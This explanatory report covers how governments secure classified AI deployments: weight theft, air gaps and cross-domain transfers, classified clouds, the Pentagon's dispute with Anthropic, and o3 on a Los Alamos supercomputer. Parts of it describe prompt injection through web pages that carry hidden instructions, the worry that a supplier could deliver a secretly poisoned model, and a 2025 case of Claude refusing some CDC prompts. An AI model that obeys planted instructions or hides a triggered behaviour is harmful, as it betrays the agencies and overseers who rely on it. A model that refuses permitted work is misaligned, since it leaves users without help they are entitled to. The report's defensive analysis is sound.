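# Secure computing for sensitive government AI programmes and the role of national security agencies

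## What governments protect and how they separate computers

Secure computing for government AI is the practice of running AI models on computers that a state keeps apart from ordinary networks because the data, the models or the uses are secret. Intelligence analysts use these systems to search and summarise reports, weapons scientists use them for help with physics and code, and military staffs use them to plan. The work depends on compute, meaning the chips, servers, networks and data centres used to train and run models. Many government projects involve only inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. In these projects, a company has already trained the model, and the agency brings it to the secret data.

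Rules for classified papers and classified computers go back decades. The protection of AI models as valuable objects in their own right is much newer, and it matters most for frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. A handful of agencies set or recommend the rules in the four countries with which the cases deal:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for the United States and helps to secure the government's own classified systems.
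- GCHQ is Britain's equivalent. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises government, companies and the public on computer security.
- The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of Britain's domestic security service MI5, advises on buildings and people: barriers, locks, vetting, insiders.
- The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) combines signals intelligence with cybersecurity, as GCHQ does.
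- ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, answers to the prime minister's office through the secretariat for defence and national security. Unlike the NSA, GCHQ and ASD, it collects no foreign intelligence.

### Four things worth protecting

The most familiar target is the secret data that staff use to train a model or include with a question, such as intelligence reports or weapons designs. Foreign intelligence services want it most. The Australian Signals Directorate (2019), in a primer on connecting sensitive networks, also lists criminals and issue-motivated groups among the outside attackers. Its internal threats include malicious or deceived insiders and administrators who make mistakes. Outside attackers may also use the supply chain, interfering with equipment during design, manufacture or delivery.

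Model weights are the trained numbers that hold a model's abilities. Whoever has a copy and enough compute can run the model. The size of the file follows from a multiplication. Take a model with one trillion parameters, a round figure chosen for illustration, and store each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes:

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes, or 2 terabytes.

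That fits on a portable drive. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours. A thief who sends it out at a hundredth of that speed to avoid notice needs eighteen or nineteen days.

Producing a model's weights requires spending on chips, electricity, data, staff and failed experiments. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the data-centre investments that AI developers have announced at hundreds of billions of dollars. That sum covers far more than any single model, but it indicates the kind of spending that a thief avoids. The thief still needs software and chips to run the model, though far fewer chips than training required. The owner cannot recall a stolen copy, and whoever holds it can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The likely attackers are states that lag behind the frontier, commercial rivals, and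 criminals who want a model without restrictions. RAND, an American research organisation, grades defences from Security Level 1 (SL1), against amateurs, to SL5, against the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so theft is not a concern until an agency trains the model further on secret material. The altered weights may then contain traces of that material, which would make them sensitive.

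The third asset is integrity, the assurance that the model, its software and its data are the ones that officials approved. A hostile state may gain more by altering the answers an analyst gets from a model than by reading the analyst's files. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), a call for information from industry, includes among its threats theft, attempts to change a system's behaviour, and damage done by autonomous AI agents that the owner has deployed. An attacker may not need to break in, because a web page or document can carry hidden instructions that a model then follows. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) includes a control against such attacks, under which organisations should treat outside content as untrusted and prevent it from overriding an agent's instructions, permissions or need for human approval.

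Users' questions can be sensitive even when the answers are public. An analyst who asks about the depth of a harbour, the tides in the second week of March and the load limit of a nearby bridge has disclosed a plan. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) addresses a similar problem by allowing officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a sensitive connection that none reveals alone. A log of questions is such a compilation. Foreign intelligence services would want to read it, and staff at the company running the model might be able to, which is one reason agencies hesitate to send even unclassified questions to a public chatbot.

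### From the secrecy stamp to the official's signature

The White House order sets three classification levels according to the harm that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The official who classifies the information must be able to identify or describe that damage. A clearance applies to the person seeking access. According to the IT Law Wiki, people may see classified information in the United States only if the agency head finds them eligible, they sign a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know. A clearance alone therefore does not entitle anyone to browse classified files, and an AI system that searched every file for every user would break the need-to-know rule unless it applied each user's permissions.

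The United States places material about intelligence sources and methods in compartments, and staff may handle this "sensitive compartmented information" only in a SCIF, a room or building constructed and accredited for the purpose. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) requires accreditation before any use, including processing and storage, so the rule applies to server halls as well as meeting rooms. The head of an intelligence agency accredits its SCIFs or names an official to do so, and a different official must decide on any waiver. Secret and ordinary Top Secret work does not necessarily need a SCIF, according to guidance in the standards library EverySpec. Physical construction matters for computers partly because a nearby eavesdropper can pick up the signals that electronic equipment emits. The Security Industry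 Association (2026), a trade body, reports that the Director of National Intelligence has set a deadline of the end of 2028 for all SCIFs in the United States to meet the current requirements.

ASD uses the term "security domain" for systems that run under one security policy and one owner. A government department typically keeps a separate domain for each classification it handles. Where two domains connect, the more trusted one is called the high side and the other the low side. A smaller domain inside a larger one is called an enclave. A draft standard for SL5 would place the systems with direct access to protected weights in a "weight enclave".

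An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and outside networks. It is a strong defence, but its weakness is that somebody still has to carry in software updates and new data. As the Australian Signals Directorate points out, passing a memory stick between two systems bridges the gap, and attackers have used removable media to cross it.

A cross-domain solution is a device or system that passes checked data between networks of different trust or classification. Unlike an ordinary firewall, which filters connections, it ends the connection, extracts the content, inspects it, and builds a new message on the other side, blocking whatever its rules do not expressly permit. Many include a data diode, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026) includes a control calling for such a system wherever a SECRET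 or TOP SECRET network meets another domain, with isolated paths for upward and downward traffic. Britain's guidance, the NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), is less prescriptive about hardware. It describes cross domain as a way to find and reduce the risks in each data flow, which buying one appliance does not achieve.

Encryption protects data on disks and on cables that the government does not control. It reduces the problem of guarding a large volume of data to that of guarding a short key. In the United States, under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* of June 2026, the NSA's director is the authority on cryptography for national security systems. These are the government systems used for intelligence, military or classified work. Quantum computers could one day break widely used encryption methods, so an adversary can record encrypted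 traffic now and may be able to decrypt it later. *Executive orders seek to hasten quantum computing* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a presidential order sets deadlines for quantum-resistant encryption.

The last stage is accreditation, an official's formal decision that a system or building may handle information of a given classification. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual* (2026), which uses the word "authorise" for systems, sets out a six-step procedure. Staff define the system, select security controls, put them in place and have an assessor test them. An authorising officer then accepts or refuses the remaining risk, and monitoring continues for as long as the system runs. The officer can also approve with limits, such as an expiry date, or withdraw approval later. The US Defense Department grades cloud services by Impact Level, and Level 6 covers information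 up to Secret.

### One document in, one answer out

An analyst in Canberra might find a public report about a foreign port and want a model on a SECRET network to compare it with secret reporting. The Australian Signals Directorate lists bringing public data into a SECRET analysis system as a typical use of a cross-domain solution.

The analyst submits the file on the low side. The cross-domain solution checks the sender and the file type, and filters remove or rebuild anything that could run as a program. The cleaned content crosses a diode, and a server on the high side builds a new file from it. Without a cross-domain solution, someone carries the file over on a disk. In that case, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Data transfers* (2026) calls for scanning the file for malicious and active content and quarantining anything that fails until a reviewer has decided what to do with it.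 Either way, a log should record who authorised the transfer, what moved, where, when, why and how.

A report from outside reaches the model together with the secret material. A virus scanner cannot detect whether an ordinary English sentence was written to steer a language model, so the Australian Signals Directorate wants outside content to be treated as untrusted even after cleaning.

A model's answer produced on the SECRET network should be treated as SECRET until somebody establishes otherwise. This principle is explicit in the 2009 White House order, which requires people who summarise classified information to carry its markings forward and put their name or identifier on the result. The order was written for human authors, so when a model drafts the summary, the duty presumably falls on the analyst who saves it.

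Sending even one paragraph of the answer back to the open network requires stricter checks than bringing data in. Under the Australian Signals Directorate controls, a person or service vetted by the chief information security officer must review the text, authorise its release and add a digital signature that reveals any later change. For a manual export, staff validate the signature, look for protective markings that do not belong on the open network, and search the text for keywords. They should also verify the transfer logs of SECRET and TOP SECRET systems in full at least once a month.

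None of these measures stops every leak. A determined insider can hide data inside an ordinary-looking image or document, and the Australian Signals Directorate acknowledges that a cross-domain solution handling complex files can only reduce the capacity of such hidden channels. Reducing capacity protects model weights far better than it protects a name or a date. Through a hidden channel of 1,000 bits per second, a secret message of a hundred words would leak in about five seconds, while the two-terabyte weights file from the earlier example would take about 500 years.

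### Ownership, location, network, cryptography

"Isolated" and "secure" are imprecise terms. A system can be separated from others in four ways, and any one of these can be used without the others.

Separation by ownership means that the government owns the machines and its own people run them, so no commercial operator can see what is on them. It does not stop hackers if the machines are on the internet. Separation by location puts the machines on a guarded site, which keeps out burglars, or on national soil, which makes it harder for a foreign court to order a seizure. Separation by network removes or controls the connections to other systems. Separation by cryptography lets several users share buildings, cables and even chips, with only their encryption keys keeping their data apart. Sharing saves money, but security then depends on whoever holds the keys and on the soundness of the hardware.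 A company's servers in a government compound with no outside connection are separate by location and network but not by ownership.

A computer must normally decrypt data to work on it, so ordinary encryption leaves the data exposed during processing. Confidential computing closes much of this gap with hardware that protects data and code from the machine's operator while they are in use. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes how the processor sets up an isolated environment, encrypts what it writes to memory and decrypts it only for the computation itself, so that the protection holds even if an attacker controls the operating system. Remote users can check that the environment is genuine through attestation, which provides cryptographic evidence that a machine is using approved hardware, software and weights. Typically, the chip computes a fingerprint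 of what it has loaded and signs it with a built-in key, and the user's system releases the decryption key only if the fingerprint matches. The UK government lists better resistance to side channels, which are leaks through such things as timing or power use, among the advances in confidential computing that AI still needs.

### Orders and advice

In the United States, a security agency may be able to order changes to national security systems but only recommend them for other systems. Under the White House memorandum, agencies that own or operate national security systems must comply with the directives of the Committee on National Security Systems, which has a chair from the National Security Council staff and four members, including the NSA's director. The director can also act alone in an emergency, directing an agency head to take any lawful action to protect a system if there is a substantial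 threat or intelligence that an adversary intends to attack. This power covers systems that others run on an agency's behalf, which can include a contractor's cloud, but the directive goes to the agency and not to the contractor.

A 2022 memorandum also let the NSA's director issue standing binding directives. The new memorandum rescinds the 2022 one and has the committee decide which of those directives to keep as its own, so older descriptions of the NSA's powers are out of date on this point.

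The NSA works with AI companies, but it can only advise a company that trains a frontier model on its own servers for commercial customers, because that company is not operating a national security system. The present administration shows little interest in changing this. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports the vice president's stated preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

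Australia combines advice and mandatory approval in a single manual. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) describes the manual as advice that organisations don't have to follow unless legislation or a lawful direction compels them to. An organisation's chief information security officer decides whether to accept the risk for systems up to SECRET, while ASD's director-general or a delegate decides for every TOP SECRET system. A cloud company may therefore disregard the manual on its commercial servers, but it cannot host Australian TOP SECRET work until ASD has approved the system.

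## Commercial clouds built for classified work in the United States

For decades American agencies kept classified data on computers they owned and ran. The CIA changed its approach in 2013, when it hired Amazon to build a cloud for the intelligence agencies under a contract that press reports valued at about $600 million. A cloud company owns the servers and rents out their use, so a customer can add capacity without building a data centre. The agencies wanted to be able to do this without a connection to the internet.

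Amazon's solution was to build classified regions. A region is a group of data centres that a cloud company runs as one unit. A classified region uses much the same servers and software as the company's public service, but it is on separate premises, has security-cleared staff and has no link to outside networks.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) opened GovCloud, its first region for government, in 2011, its first Top Secret region in 2014 and its first Secret region in 2017. GovCloud handles sensitive but unclassified work. By June 2025, AWS had two Top Secret regions and was adding a second Secret one, according to Nextgov's *AWS launches second secret cloud region for defense, intel customers* (2025). With two regions at the same classification level, an agency can spread a system across sites and keep data nearer to its users. Microsoft, Google and Oracle also sell classified cloud services,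 and Australia has ordered a Top Secret cloud from AWS.

Level 2 on the Defense Department's scale of Impact Levels is for public and other low-risk information. Levels 4 and 5 are for controlled unclassified information, which law or policy protects, such as export-controlled designs. Level 6, the highest, is for Secret information. The intelligence agencies accredit Top Secret clouds under their own rules, so a company that promises capacity at "Impact Level 6 and above" presumably means Secret and Top Secret.

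AI companies and their models need approval separate from the cloud's Impact Level. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, needed several approvals, described in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees contractors' handling of secrets, vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. Claude received authorisation for Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025, about three months after the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security customers, on platforms run by partner companies. According to German's *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (2026), Claude reached the classified networks through a 2024 deal with Amazon and the software company Palantir.

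### How a new model version reaches an air-gapped region

Claude's route is unusually well documented because Anthropic's evidence in a lawsuit against the Pentagon describes how models are delivered, tested and replaced. Public accounts of the physical transfer are less detailed, so steps 2 to 4 below are based on general practice for classified networks.

1. The AI company finishes a version and offers it to the Defense Department or to a prime contractor, the firm that holds the main contract. Officials confirm that the contract, the supplier's clearance and the cloud region's authorisation all cover the intended use.
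2. The company hands over the weights and the software needed to run them. Staff carry the files in on disks or send them through a one-way cross-domain solution. Even a very large model takes hours to copy, not weeks, so this step causes little of the delay.
3. Scanners look for malicious code, and staff check a digital fingerprint of the files against the one that the company supplied. Some file formats for weights can carry a program that runs when the model loads, which is a reason to insist on a format that holds only numbers. A scan of those numbers cannot reveal how the model will behave.
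4. Engineers with clearances install the model on the region's chips and connect it to the local systems for logins, permissions and logs. Ordinary AI software often fetches components from the internet as it starts. Here the engineers must bring every component in beforehand.
5. The cloud company and the Defense Department test the security of the installation and evaluate the model independently. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its responses with earlier baselines and with human answers. Anthropic does not perform or supervise these tests, though it responds to feedback. Officials then decide whether to approve the model for operational use.
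6. The approved model stays as it is. Anthropic cannot patch Claude as a software company patches a word processor. It trains a new model to replace the old one completely, and the new model goes through testing and approval again.

Commercial customers can usually switch to a new model on the day of its release, while users of a classified region have to wait for it to be tested. Microsoft's first GPT-4 service on an isolated Top Secret cloud went live in May 2024, about fourteen months after OpenAI released the model to the public. Some of that time was spent building the service, so later versions should arrive faster, but they will still need testing.

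Chips lag for a different reason. An air-gapped cloud cannot shift work to idle machines in another region, as a public cloud can, so it is limited to the machines already inside it. Each new generation of chips must go through purchasing and supply-chain checks before engineers can install it in an accredited hall with enough power and cooling. In August 2026, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia announced a large order for classified work, part of a programme that will install chips during 2027 and 2028. Agencies seldom disclose which chips their classified regions already hold, so outsiders cannot measure the lag precisely.

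Slow approval can hold a system back even without an air gap. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform for unclassified work, opened in December 2025. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an unnamed official who pays for Claude at home and reports doing in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features: GenAI.mil had no way for other software to call its models, no way to build agents and no access to the user's inbox. This is one person's estimate about an unclassified system, but it suggests that putting a recent model on a government network brings only part of the benefit if the tools around it are missing.

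### What runs and what companies have announced

Companies announced several expansions of classified computing in 2026, and the announcements mix working services with intentions.

| Project | Announced | Stated size | Status at announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Secret cloud for contractors | June 2026 | Up to $20 million in credits over three years | Running in one region |
| Amazon's credits for intelligence agencies | June 2026 | Up to $1 billion through October 2030 | Open to agencies that move work |
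| CoreWeave and Leidos AI cloud | July 2026 | Data centres with SCIF accreditation | Planned |
| Amazon and Nvidia federal AI capacity | August 2026 | 100,000 AI chips | Planned |

Firms that design weapons for the Pentagon hold classified files of their own and generally had to build isolated computer rooms for them. With AWS Secret Cloud for Industry, a contractor connects its secure premises to Amazon's Secret region by a private line and pays for the computing it uses. Amazon holds a provisional authorisation at Impact Level 6 from the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's network, and each contractor also goes through the counterintelligence agency's approval process. Northrop Grumman, the aircraft and missile maker, was the first user. Amazon says customers can set up a classified environment in days, compared with months for buying hardware and fitting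 out a building, but this comparison leaves out the time a contractor spends getting approval.

An intelligence agency that moves a qualifying system from its own machines to Amazon's cloud receives credit there. Amazon presents this as a way to escape old hardware and the suppliers that agencies are tied to, but the credits also give agencies a reason to concentrate more of their work with Amazon. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said his agency would take part and that its analysts already use language models for translation and routine work. In the same week, NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for nuclear weapons, announced a Secret-level cloud with Amazon for its own data.

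CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to the largest AI developers, is at an earlier stage. It intends to run its cloud in SCIF-accredited data centres for intelligence and defence customers. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the defence contractor Leidos will handle accreditation, secure architecture and cyber operations, which a commercial cloud company cannot easily do alone. CoreWeave's release describes what the company "plans to offer", and the plan depends on approval of the finished system, which officials have yet to give.

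The Amazon and Nvidia plan is the largest by number of chips. *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* (Edwards, 2026) reports that 100,000 graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI models, will serve federal work at Impact Level 6 and above. Amazon plans to add 2 million of these chips worldwide in 2027 and 2028, so the government's share is about 5 per cent. In November 2025, Amazon had already promised to spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing across GovCloud and its Secret and Top Secret regions, a figure that Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (2026) repeats. That sum may well include the government's Nvidia chips, so adding the two announcements together could count the same investment twice.

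### Need to know inside a model

All of these clouds keep outsiders away from secret files. Agencies also restrict their own staff to the files they need for their work. This compartmentalisation limits what one spy or careless employee can expose, but it is hard to reconcile with AI models, which become more useful as they draw on more files.

Training causes the worst of the problem. When an agency trains a model on its reports, every document adjusts the same set of weights. Afterwards, nobody can find the weights that hold a given report and lock them as an administrator would lock a folder. Anyone allowed to question the model might, with the right prompts, extract something from any file used in training. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, gave German the example of an Iraq specialist who should not see reports from agents inside China's weapons programme. If the specialist's AI assistant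 was trained on those reports, a few questions might reveal the agents' names.

The usual proposal is to keep secret files out of training and retrieve relevant passages from them when needed, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Software first splits the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an analyst asks a question, the software converts it the same way and finds the passages whose numbers are closest. It gives the model those passages with the question, and the model writes an answer from them. The model's weights do not change. Many such systems also erase the questions and answers at the end of the session.

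Enforcing need to know then depends on which passages the software may search. If the Iraq specialist's library contains only Iraq reports, a question about China finds nothing. If the agency instead builds one index of everything and lets the software search all of it, she can retrieve reports she has no need to see, as she could with the trained model. She can also get them faster, because a search tool returns exact text that a model might have garbled. The safe design checks the user's permissions before the search begins. Asking the model to withhold restricted passages is weaker, because by then it has already read them.

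Even strict access controls on a document collection leave some risk. A model can compare a thousand reports far faster than a person can, and its answer may be a compilation revealing enough for officials to classify under the 2009 White House order. Someone has to notice when this happens. The labels on old files also have to be right, because the first search can turn up a report that a clerk mislabelled years ago and that nobody would have found by hand.

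Agencies that want to train on secrets could keep a separate model for each compartment and admit only people cleared for everything in its training data. That would preserve the rule, but agencies would have to run many models, each trained on a narrow range of information. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another former CIA analyst, described the choice to German as a Catch-22, because a model with too little information cannot do its job.

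Some of the people recommending retrieval also sell products for it. Raymond runs Unstructured, which prepares files for retrieval libraries. Ask Sage, which gives officials access to commercial models and their own restricted data, had 14,000 government teams as subscribers in April 2026. The argument against training a model on secrets with different access restrictions follows from how training works, so this commercial interest does not make it wrong. The sellers' assurances about how well access controls work in practice deserve more caution.

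### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Claude was one of the few large language models approved for the Pentagon's classified networks when the Pentagon and Anthropic began to dispute the terms of its use. Most of what follows comes from the August 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which draws on emails, memoranda and sworn statements filed by both sides.

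Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to be used in combat without human supervision, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law.

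On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every departmental contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next afternoon President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

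The formal designation followed on 3 March. Two days later, the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and challenges under them go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The statute defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. She held that this covers covert acts but not a supplier's open arguments about its contract. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. On 4 March, the day after the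 designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin's order permanently blocks the challenged measures but leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found ample support for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk the statute covers. The court reasoned that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC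 v. United States Department of War*.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even where nothing suggests hostility. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018. Until the court acts, Anthropic remains excluded from the Defense Department's systems, while Judge Lin's order protects it from the wider boycott.

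### Who controls a model once it is inside

The two sides disagreed about what a supplier can still do to a model behind an air gap. The Pentagon first warned, in Michael's March memorandum, that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector work, replied in a sworn statement that once the model runs on a Defense Department system, the company cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitor in Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot block an answer, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

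The government did not rebut this. It later told the court that real-time access was not its true concern, and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a future version it had secretly poisoned. This narrower argument is better because testers can see how a model responds to the prompts they try, but can't read its weights well enough to rule out a hidden response to one they didn't try. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the appeals court's hearing in May.

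However, the same is true of every model that might replace Claude. The government conceded before Judge Lin that Claude is technically no riskier than other AI models of its kind. Anthropic differed in that the department had lost trust in it, but the judge saw nothing in the record to suggest that the company would commit sabotage. Some of the government's conduct is also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered compelling Anthropic to keep supplying the military, and officials kept discussing the use of Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, after the designation.

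Control over how the military uses a model is separate from technical access, and the Pentagon's objection on this point does not depend on sabotage. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in an April post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, wrote for the institute that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two prohibitions.

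Anthropic holds that it accepts the military's authority over military decisions but may still decline to sell a product for uses it cannot safely serve. Its restrictions were promises in a contract, and the company could not detect or prevent a breach on an isolated network. A "veto" would therefore have meant suing afterwards or refusing to supply the next version. Commanders might reasonably dislike even that, since they could not be sure of a replacement during a war. But the department could have avoided the problem by choosing a supplier with other terms, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the switch.

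A supplier keeps one kind of influence over a model inside the air gap, through the way it trained the model. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and a model still refuses them after its weights are moved to a classified network. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and the court saw no sign of malice. An agency can test for such refusals before it approves a model for a classified network. If it discovers one later, it can work around the refusal or, if the contract and its access to the weights permit, retrain the model. If it can do neither, it needs another model.

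The Pentagon took more than half a year to change models. On 10 September Michael told reporters, including Vincent, that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Claude and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said users of Maven, the military's Palantir-built targeting and intelligence system, preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster, though he had an interest in presenting the change as a success. He also said that, regardless of the quarrel, the department had made a mistake by relying on a single model. Using several models would reduce the harm from losing one supplier, but the department would have to test and approve every new version of each.

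## A company's AI model on a nuclear weapons laboratory's computer

Claude became available on the Pentagon's classified networks through servers that other companies own. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, instead installed one of its models for secret work on Venado, a government supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Physicists designed the first atomic bombs at the laboratory, and its scientists still help maintain the American nuclear stockpile. It belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, and a contractor, Triad National Security, runs it.

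### How o3 came to Venado

OpenAI and the laboratory announced their agreement on 30 January 2025. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), OpenAI promised "o1 or another o-series model" and named Microsoft as its partner. The o-series are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. The same day, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado would move to a classified network, where its researchers would share the computer with those from Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two nuclear weapons laboratories.

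The model was o3, which OpenAI had released to the public in April 2025. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, by Joshua Keating, who visited Los Alamos in January 2026, reports that an OpenAI representative brought the weights to the laboratory in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed guards. This account rests on one article, whose publisher discloses a partnership with OpenAI. It is believable because a few portable drives can hold even a very large model, and sending them by courier keeps the files off networks in transit.

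Sources differ on when Venado itself moved to the classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (8 May 2025) describes the machine as moving there, which had always been the plan. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that Venado had moved "earlier this year" and was now running o3. Vox puts the move in August. These accounts are consistent if the laboratory started the work in May and finished it that summer. Vox also reports that researchers used the system for a wide range of science before the move. If they used o3 for any of that work, its weights may have spent up to three months on a machine outside the classified network.

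Los Alamos had o3 running on a classified network by the August announcement, a little over four months after the model's public release. Microsoft's first GPT-4 service on a Top Secret cloud came about fourteen months after GPT-4's release. Los Alamos was probably faster largely because it already had the computer, the building and the cleared staff.

Venado has 2,560 Nvidia superchips that each pair an ordinary processor with a graphics processor, and another 920 that have only ordinary processors. It was the world's 19th-fastest supercomputer in August 2025. Researchers type questions at their desks much as they would into ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at the laboratory, told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start and that he was surprised how quickly people came to depend on the tool.

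Most of the uses in the January announcements were civilian, such as treating disease and protecting the power grid. After the move, the laboratory listed research on how plutonium ages and on safeguards against biological threats. The ageing matters because the United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, so its scientists rely on records of more than 1,000 earlier tests and on simulations of how a weapon would behave after damage or decay. Conventional physics programs run the simulations, and a language model can help to write their code, choose which cases to run and interpret the results.

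OpenAI described the weapons work as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, went further, telling Vox that AI might also help to improve the weapons, for instance with an explosive less likely to go off if dropped, or with parts that are cheaper to make.

### Two parties with secrets to keep

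The laboratory and OpenAI each put information on Venado that they had reason to keep from the other. The laboratory's questions and files contain nuclear secrets that OpenAI should not see. OpenAI's model weights would be very valuable to anyone who copied them, and the laboratory's administrators control the machine that stores them.

Venado has no connection to the internet, so it cannot send prompts or answers back to OpenAI. This solves most of the laboratory's half of the problem, but it also prevents OpenAI from catching misuse in its usual way, by monitoring requests on its own servers. For the nuclear work, OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from researchers with security clearances, who can discuss a secret project without the rest of the company learning about it. The announcement does not specify who conducts the review or whether OpenAI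 can refuse a use. Once a use is approved, OpenAI has to trust the laboratory to keep to what they agreed.

OpenAI's model weights are harder to protect, because a computer has to load them to run the model, and whoever administers a computer can normally copy the files on it. The laboratory's fences, guards and vetting help against foreign spies, who would want the weapons data as well as the weights. These measures do less against a cleared employee who copies the weights to another classified machine for convenience, or against a government that decides to keep using a model after a dispute with its supplier. The second possibility is plausible, since the Pentagon threatened in February 2026 to compel Anthropic to supply Claude.

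| Safeguard | Public information |
|---|---|
| Delivery of the weights | Locked briefcases and armed guards, according to Vox |
| Connections | A classified network, closed to the internet |
| Users | Researchers at the three weapons laboratories |
| Nuclear uses | Selective review, with advice from cleared OpenAI researchers |
| Encryption of the weights on Venado | Not disclosed |
| Limits on copying by administrators | Not disclosed |
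| Custody of the logs of prompts and answers | Not disclosed |
| Deletion of old weights after an update | Not disclosed |

Confidential computing could in principle protect the weights from the laboratory, because only chips that passed attestation would receive the decryption key. On an isolated network, however, the server that releases the key also has to be on site, where the laboratory controls the power, cabling and physical access. OpenAI could seal the key in tamper-resistant hardware or send a cleared employee to enter it. Either measure would stop casual copying, but it would be much harder to stop a determined laboratory with permanent possession of the machine.

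The arrangement also has to satisfy the laboratory's security officers, who want to inspect software before it enters a classified network and would distrust a sealed package. The parties could let the officers inspect the software, then configure the chips to accept only that version, while keeping the weights encrypted.

Keeping these details secret is reasonable because a thief could use them, but it means outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI's weights are safer at Los Alamos than in the company's own data centres. The legal position is clearer, because the binding directives for national security systems cover Venado but not OpenAI's commercial servers.

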